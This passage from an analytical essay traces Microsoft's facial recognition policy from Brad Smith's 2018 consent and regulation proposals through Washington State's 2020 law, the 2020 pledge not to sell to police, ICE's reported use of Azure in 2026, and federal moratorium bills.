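Suppose a woman lives in a town with one grocery, and the next is 40 miles away. The grocery puts up a sign saying it uses facial recognition. Under Smith's rule she consents by going in, but she needs food and would have gone in whatever the sign said. The shop loses no business, so it has no reason to change. If a second grocery across the road did not scan faces, she would have a real choice, at least until that one put up a sign too. She also has to accept every use of the technology at once. She might not mind a camera that looks for known shoplifters, but object to a record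 of every shelf she stops at.

Asking her to sign a form would not solve this by itself, because she has no real choice if the shop can turn her away for refusing. Smith seemed to recognise the problem at Brookings, where he called consent more complicated than notice and said it was worth discussing extra protections to make sure "that people have a choice". He presented the sign as a quick first step and acknowledged that Europe already went further.

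Illinois also had a stricter consent rule than the one Smith proposed. In July, Gulf News had suggested that Microsoft might be trying to get ahead of strict state laws. Smith's hope that a state would act first counts against this. But a federal law based on his consent rule would have left people in Illinois worse off if it had overridden the state's law, although Smith did not ask for it to do so.

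### The July questions and the six principles

The December proposals answered some of Smith's eight questions better than others:

| Question in July | Proposal in December | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of police use, and limits on unaided matches as evidence | Human review of consequential decisions; a court order for ongoing surveillance of a specified person | Whether a court could rely on an unaided match; searches of single photographs and old video |
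| Civilian oversight of national security uses | None | The whole question |
| Legal measures against racial profiling | Tests for bias, human review, and a reminder that discrimination law still applies | Whether profiling needs a new prohibition |
| Minimum accuracy | Documentation and independent testing | What minimum to set if competition fails |
| Visible notice in shops | Yes, a conspicuous notice | How much the notice must explain |
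| Consent before collecting images | Entering after a notice counts as consent | People with no alternative; later uses of the data |
| A right to know which stored photographs carry one's name | None specific to facial recognition | Whether a general privacy law would provide it |
| Legal rights after a misidentification | None | The whole question |

West asked what recourse a misidentified person should have. Smith responded by discussing accuracy and did not return to the question. He spoke favourably of the rights Europeans already had to access their stored data, but he did not include those rights in his proposals.

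Smith did keep his July promise to publish principles for Microsoft's own work. The company would put six into effect by the end of March 2019:

1. **Fairness:** work to develop and deploy facial recognition in a way that treats everyone fairly.
2. **Transparency:** document and explain what the technology can and cannot do.
3. **Accountability:** encourage and help customers to keep people in control of consequential uses.
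4. **Non-discrimination:** prohibit customers from using it for unlawful discrimination.
5. **Notice and consent:** encourage private customers to notify people and obtain their consent.
6. **Lawful surveillance:** advocate safeguards on police surveillance, and refuse to deploy the technology where Microsoft believes it would put democratic freedoms at risk.

The prohibition on unlawful discrimination covered only what the law already forbade. Microsoft would only encourage notice, which Smith wanted the law to require. That fits his view that a company cannot easily hold itself to stricter rules than its rivals, but shoppers would gain little until a law passed. The surveillance principle could cost Microsoft sales. Smith said it applied worldwide and that Microsoft had already refused to license its technology to some governments. But Microsoft would decide for itself which uses endangered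 freedom, and it did not rule out selling to the police.

### The coalition letters of January 2019

Google went further that December. In an announcement mainly about screening for diabetic eye disease, it wrote that its cloud division would not offer "general-purpose facial recognition APIs" until it had dealt with the technical and policy problems they raised. (APIs let customers' programs use a service such as Face API.) A large company could therefore hold back the technology without a law, although Google had no such product to withdraw and gave up less than Microsoft would have.

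On 15 January 2019 a coalition of more than 85 groups, led by the ACLU, wrote to Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It asked each company not to provide facial recognition to governments.

Google received the kindest letter, which the ACLU (2019) published. The coalition was "encouraged" by Google's first steps and asked the company to commit fully to never releasing a product that governments could use. The coalition generously read Google's December statement as a promise not to sell any facial recognition product until the dangers had been addressed, although Google had mentioned only general-purpose services from its cloud division.

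In the letter to Microsoft, which Human Rights Watch (2019) posted, the coalition commended the company for acknowledging the risks but called Smith's safeguards "wholly inadequate". Less bias, notices for shoppers and court orders for tracking individuals would not stop a government from building a system to watch everyone. The rally example supports this, at least for the wording Smith had proposed. The coalition also argued that a meaningful debate about ethical use was impossible if the technology was already spreading to government agencies. Guliani had raised the same objection in July, and Smith's December proposals had not resolved it.

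The coalition was harshest on Amazon. In a letter also posted by Human Rights Watch (2019), it accused the company of ignoring communities' concerns and pushing the technology further into government hands. The letter cited reports that Amazon had discussed Rekognition with ICE and that the FBI was trying it out. It also attacked Bezos for saying in October that society eventually develops an "immune response" to bad uses of new technology. *Coalition Pressures Amazon, Microsoft, and Google to Keep Facial Recognition Surveillance Away* (Abril, 2019) reports that Amazon responded by defending Rekognition's accuracy at the 99% threshold.

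The coalition held Microsoft up to Amazon as a better example because of Smith's public statements and promises, but both companies still sold facial recognition and neither had agreed to stop selling it to governments. Narayan, whose organisation signed the letters, considered the statements from Microsoft and Google inadequate but a sign of progress.

Another signatory, Steven Renderos of the Center for Media Justice, hoped that companies' refusals to sell facial recognition would help pressure governments to ban it. Smith had argued in July that one company's refusal would achieve little while others kept selling, but a refusal could add to the political pressure Renderos wanted even if the police found another seller.

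## Laws, sales and Microsoft's work for ICE from 2019 to 2026

### Washington State's law

In December 2018, Smith said he expected a state or city to regulate facial recognition before Congress did. Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, did so on 31 March 2020, when Governor Jay Inslee signed a law on the technology. The legislature had deadlocked a year earlier over whether to ban it, Smith recalled in *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, a Microsoft post published the day of the signing. Smith called the new law the first anywhere devoted exclusively to safeguards on facial recognition. Some cities had already gone further and banned their own agencies from using the technology.

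The act, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), passed the Senate by 27 votes to 21 and the House by 53 to 43, and took effect on 1 July 2021. It lets state and local agencies use facial recognition but sets conditions. A county sheriff who wants to buy a face-matching product, for example, must first file a notice with the county council stating what it is for. The sheriff must then write an "accountability report" covering how long the office will keep data, how often the software makes false matches and how it might affect civil rights. The office must take public comments, hold at least three community meetings and publish the final report at least 90 days before it starts using the software. It must also train its staff.

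The seller must also disclose complaints of bias and provide a technical connection through which independent testers can evaluate the product, much as Smith had proposed in 2018. If they find material and unfair differences between groups of people, the seller has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce them. The act sets no minimum accuracy. An agency only has to explain how it will address independently measured error rates above 1%, and the act doesn't specify which kind of error counts. If the 1% refers to false matches between pairs of strangers, it is far too lenient for searches of a large database.

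The limits on surveillance depend on what the agency wants to do:

| Use | Condition |
|---|---|
| Searching a database for the face in a single photograph | No warrant |
| Following a particular person through public places over time, live or in old footage | A warrant or an emergency |
| Identifying people live or nearly live | A warrant or an emergency |
| Tracking someone unidentified and keeping the face template for more than 48 hours | A warrant or an emergency |
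| Using any of the last three methods to find a missing person | A court order, if the results are likely to be relevant |
| Recording who took part in a lawful protest | Forbidden |

Washington's act goes further than Smith's proposal of December 2018. The court order he proposed would not have stopped police from filming a rally and later identifying everyone there. The act forbids agencies to use the software to record how people exercise their rights to free speech and assembly. Police also cannot rely on a match alone to establish probable cause, and agencies must tell criminal defendants before trial that they used the software on them. These rules partly address Smith's July question about using unaided matches as evidence. But the act covers only public agencies, so it does not protect shoppers if the only grocery store in town uses the software. It also gives people whom the software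 misidentifies no new right to compensation.

Under the act, a detective can search mugshots for the face of a suspected shoplifter without a warrant. The sponsor's own party, the Washington Senate Democrats, overstated the act's limits in *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020), where it wrote that the act limited facial recognition to gathering evidence of serious crimes with a search warrant.

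Senator Joe Nguyen, who sponsored Washington's facial recognition bill, worked for Microsoft when the legislature was not in session, as Smith acknowledged in his post. This was a plain conflict of interest, because the bill regulated a product that Nguyen's employer sold. It does not show that Microsoft dictated the text. Nine other senators also sponsored the bill, and the House changed it before it passed. The ACLU's Washington affiliate wrote that Microsoft had "strongly supported" the first version, which the affiliate thought so weak that it undermined privacy protections in the state constitution. Microsoft was also active in other states. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* describes similar bills in four states and a draft that a Microsoft lobbyist circulated in Hawaii.

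### The ACLU's objections to the act

The ACLU of Washington had supported two moratorium bills that year. In its *ACLU-WA Statement on Insufficient Facial Recognition Regulations (SB 6280) Becoming Law*, Jennifer Lee, who ran the group's technology work, said the communities that government surveillance had historically targeted should decide whether agencies could use facial recognition at all, as well as how. Smith thought arguing about whether agencies could use it had caused the deadlock of 2019, and he praised legislators for turning to how they could use it. Those he thanked included Representative Debra Entenman, who had sponsored one of the two moratorium bills.

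Smith was comparing the act with having no law, while Lee was comparing it with a moratorium. Before the act, a Washington police department could buy facial recognition without holding a meeting or publishing a report, so the act added limits. Under a moratorium, the department could not have used the software at all. The ACLU also feared that weak rules would make the technology respectable and help it spread. That is plausible, because a legislature that has just passed a law on a subject has less reason to return to it, but it is hard to test.

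The ACLU overstated its case when it wrote that agencies could scan whole crowds at football stadiums "without any restrictions". Under the act, police would need a warrant or an emergency to pick out known people live. But they could film the crowd and search the footage later, as long as they did not track anyone over time or choose people for a forbidden reason such as religion or race. The act does not specify how long they would have to wait to avoid its rule on "near real-time" identification.

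The ACLU's criticism of enforcement was better supported. The act sets no penalty for an agency that ignores it, and councils receive the accountability reports but do not have to approve them. The ACLU also said that agencies could use the software while they wrote their reports, but this is true only of products already under contract in July 2021, and only until the agency renews or extends the contract.

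It also objected that agencies could use facial recognition in decisions to deny people housing, health care or food, so long as those decisions were subject to "meaningful human review". Smith's post made this safeguard sound stronger than it is by saying that a human must verify the person's identity where the software might lead to a denial of service. The act requires "review or oversight" by a trained person with the authority to change the decision, and a reviewer could meet that standard without looking at the two faces being matched.

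The legislature had included a 21-member task force in the act, a smaller version of the expert commission that Smith wanted from Congress. Eight members were to come from groups representing communities affected by surveillance, and a report was due in September 2021. Inslee vetoed the task force, calling its purpose "very important" but saying the budget contained no money for it. Smith's post did not mention the veto, which removed the only part of the act that gave those groups a formal role beyond commenting at meetings.

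### The pledge not to sell to police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their facial recognition sales within days. IBM left the business, Amazon halted sales to police for a year, and Microsoft then promised not to sell the technology to police until there was a national law (Axios' *Bill would ban police use of face recognition* (2020)). BuzzFeed News quoted Microsoft as saying it would wait for "a strong national law grounded in human rights".

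This was much closer to what the ACLU's Guliani had asked of Microsoft in July 2018 than to what Smith had offered then. Smith had argued that one company's refusal would achieve little if others kept selling. But IBM and Amazon had also left the market, at least temporarily, so Microsoft's most obvious rivals would no longer take the sales it refused, though smaller specialist firms still wanted them.

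The promise probably changed little for Microsoft at first, because the company said it was not selling facial recognition to US police departments at the time. Microsoft also kept the right to decide whether a future law was strong enough. The promise covered "police departments", which did not clearly include federal agencies such as ICE, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

The ACLU pressed this point a week later, when it released emails it had obtained by suing the DEA and the FBI. The ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System to Federal Law Enforcement* describes Microsoft's repeated attempts to sell the software to the DEA. The agency piloted the software, and Microsoft gave DEA staff several demonstrations and a training session at the company's office in Reston, Virginia. Microsoft would not tell the ACLU whether the new pledge applied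 to such agencies, and it did not immediately answer when BuzzFeed News asked whether it had ever supplied them.

The emails run from September 2017 to December 2018. Microsoft was courting the DEA ten months before Smith's post and kept trying to sell to it until at least November 2018, four months after the post, according to Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly tried to sell facial recognition tech to the DEA*. This did not break any of Smith's four commitments, since he had never offered to stop selling to law enforcement, but it does show how little "moving more deliberately" ruled out. Smith had written in July 2018 that Microsoft turned down some customers because of the risks to human rights, but in this case the DEA held back. It had not bought the technology by November, partly because it had seen the FBI criticized for using facial recognition.

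Microsoft later wrote the police restriction into its terms for Face API, which forbid use "by or for" a US police department. Since 2022, organisations have also had to apply for access to the matching functions and explain what they want them for. In May 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban on facial recognition to the rules for Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. These models can analyse photographs, so a police supplier could have tried to build a face-matching product around them. The new rules also barred law enforcement worldwide from using the service for live facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras.

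A customer that breaks these terms can lose the service, so they are firmer than a public promise. But the American ban still refers to police departments, so the question about the DEA and ICE has no clear answer. The terms apply to Microsoft's own AI services and do not settle what happens when an agency rents storage and computing power on Azure to run another company's software, the problem Smith raised in 2018 and left unsolved.

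### What ICE kept on Azure

ICE was still a Microsoft customer in 2026, and a much larger one. In February, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported on leaked files about the agency's use of Microsoft's cloud. ICE stored about 400 terabytes of data on Azure in July 2025 and almost 1,400 by the end of January 2026. Singh (2026) reported for Reuters that the agency's budget and workforce grew quickly over those months as it stepped up arrests and deportations.

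The files also showed ICE using Microsoft's AI tools for analysing images and video, so Zander's June 2018 assurance that Microsoft was doing no AI work for the agency was no longer true.

Windows Central's *Microsoft Azure data usage by ICE triples as reports question Microsoft's connection* notes that the files did not list the types of information on the servers. An agency that hires thousands of people and opens more detention centres will store more email and personnel records, and perhaps a great deal of security camera footage, even if it does nothing new with them. A tool that can search video for objects or speech does not necessarily match faces. The files are good evidence that ICE had come to depend more on Microsoft, but weak evidence about any particular kind of surveillance.

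ICE's best-known facial recognition tool is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that agents use to scan people's faces in the street. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objects that ICE gives people no right to refuse a scan and keeps the data for 15 years. The Department of Homeland Security lists the Japanese company NEC, not Microsoft, as the app's supplier.

Microsoft replied that it supplied ICE with cloud-based productivity and collaboration tools and did not believe the agency was using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms forbid. Its description of the tools resembles the list of office functions that Nadella and Zander gave in 2018, and does not account for the video tools. Microsoft did not explain how it had checked its belief about surveillance, and Smith had pointed out in 2018 how hard it is for a company to control what others do with its infrastructure.

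Microsoft added in its 2026 reply that Congress, the executive branch and the courts could draw "clear legal lines" around law enforcement's use of new technologies. Smith had made the same argument in July 2018, but he had also given Congress questions to answer and proposed a commission to work on them, whereas the 2026 reply contained no proposal. Microsoft had also been waiting nearly eight years for a law, so it could no longer present the lack of one as a brief gap while legislators caught up.

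Microsoft had also shown that it could act without a law. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the same three outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft was enforcing its own ban on mass surveillance, which did not require it to regulate the Israeli government. The case weakens any claim that an infrastructure supplier has to wait for legislators, but it does not prove that Microsoft should have treated ICE the same way, since the leaked files gave no comparable detail about what ICE was storing.

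No Azure for Apartheid, a group led by Microsoft workers that had protested the Israeli contracts, responded by calling on the company to end its relationship with ICE, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft's ties with ICE come under fire amidst allegations that the company's cloud and AI technology are being used to support mass surveillance*. Employees had made the same demand in June 2018.

### Bills in Congress

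Congress appears never to have created the expert commission. It came closest in February 2020, when Senators Jeff Merkley and Cory Booker introduced a bill to stop the federal government from using facial recognition until a commission had recommended rules. The bill, which did not pass, would have combined Smith's commission with the pause that Guliani wanted.

Congress has not passed a general law on facial recognition. At the end of 2024 the Congressional Research Service found that no federal law specifically governed law enforcement's use of the technology (Biometric Update's *US election rolls over unresolved biometrics oversight debates*), and in May 2026 it was still setting out options for legislators. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing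 a terrorist attack.

Several of the bills introduced in 2026 were about immigration enforcement. A House bill proposed in January would limit Mobile Fortify to ports of entry, where officers already check travellers' identities. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, introduced on 5 February, would ban ICE and Customs and Border Protection from buying or using facial recognition and make them delete the data they had collected (Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). In June nine House Democrats proposed a moratorium on certain surveillance and data analysis contracts at the Department of Homeland Security. That bill has been with a subcommittee since 7 July (LegiScan, *US HB9314*, 2026). Depending on which contracts it covers, it could affect cloud suppliers that a ban on facial recognition alone would not.

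The broadest proposal is the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. Merkley, Jayapal, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ayanna Pressley announced the first version in June 2020, after it emerged that Michigan police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a faulty match. That version failed, as did those of 2021 and 2023. Jayapal's office announced a fourth on 25 September 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried.

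IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that the bill would bar federal agencies from using, or spending federal money on, systems that identify people by their faces, voices, gait or other permanent physical characteristics until Congress passed another law to allow it. State and local governments would have to adopt similar moratoriums to receive certain federal grants, including some for police. Courts could not admit information that an agency had gathered in violation of the act. People whose biometric data an agency had used unlawfully could sue, and state attorneys general could also enforce the act.

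The right to sue would give people a remedy that both Smith's December 2018 proposals and Washington's act lacked. The grant condition would pressure local police to stop using the technology without directly ordering them to, though a city that could do without the money could keep using it. States could still pass their own laws on the technology.

Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to police until a strong national law existed. The act would meet that condition, but it would also halt most police use, leaving few departments to sell to. Smith had wanted a law that permitted facial recognition under conditions, as Washington's does.

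The bill's prospects are poor. Its named sponsors are all Democrats, Republicans control both houses, and it has apparently not advanced since its introduction. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to introduce it a fifth time.
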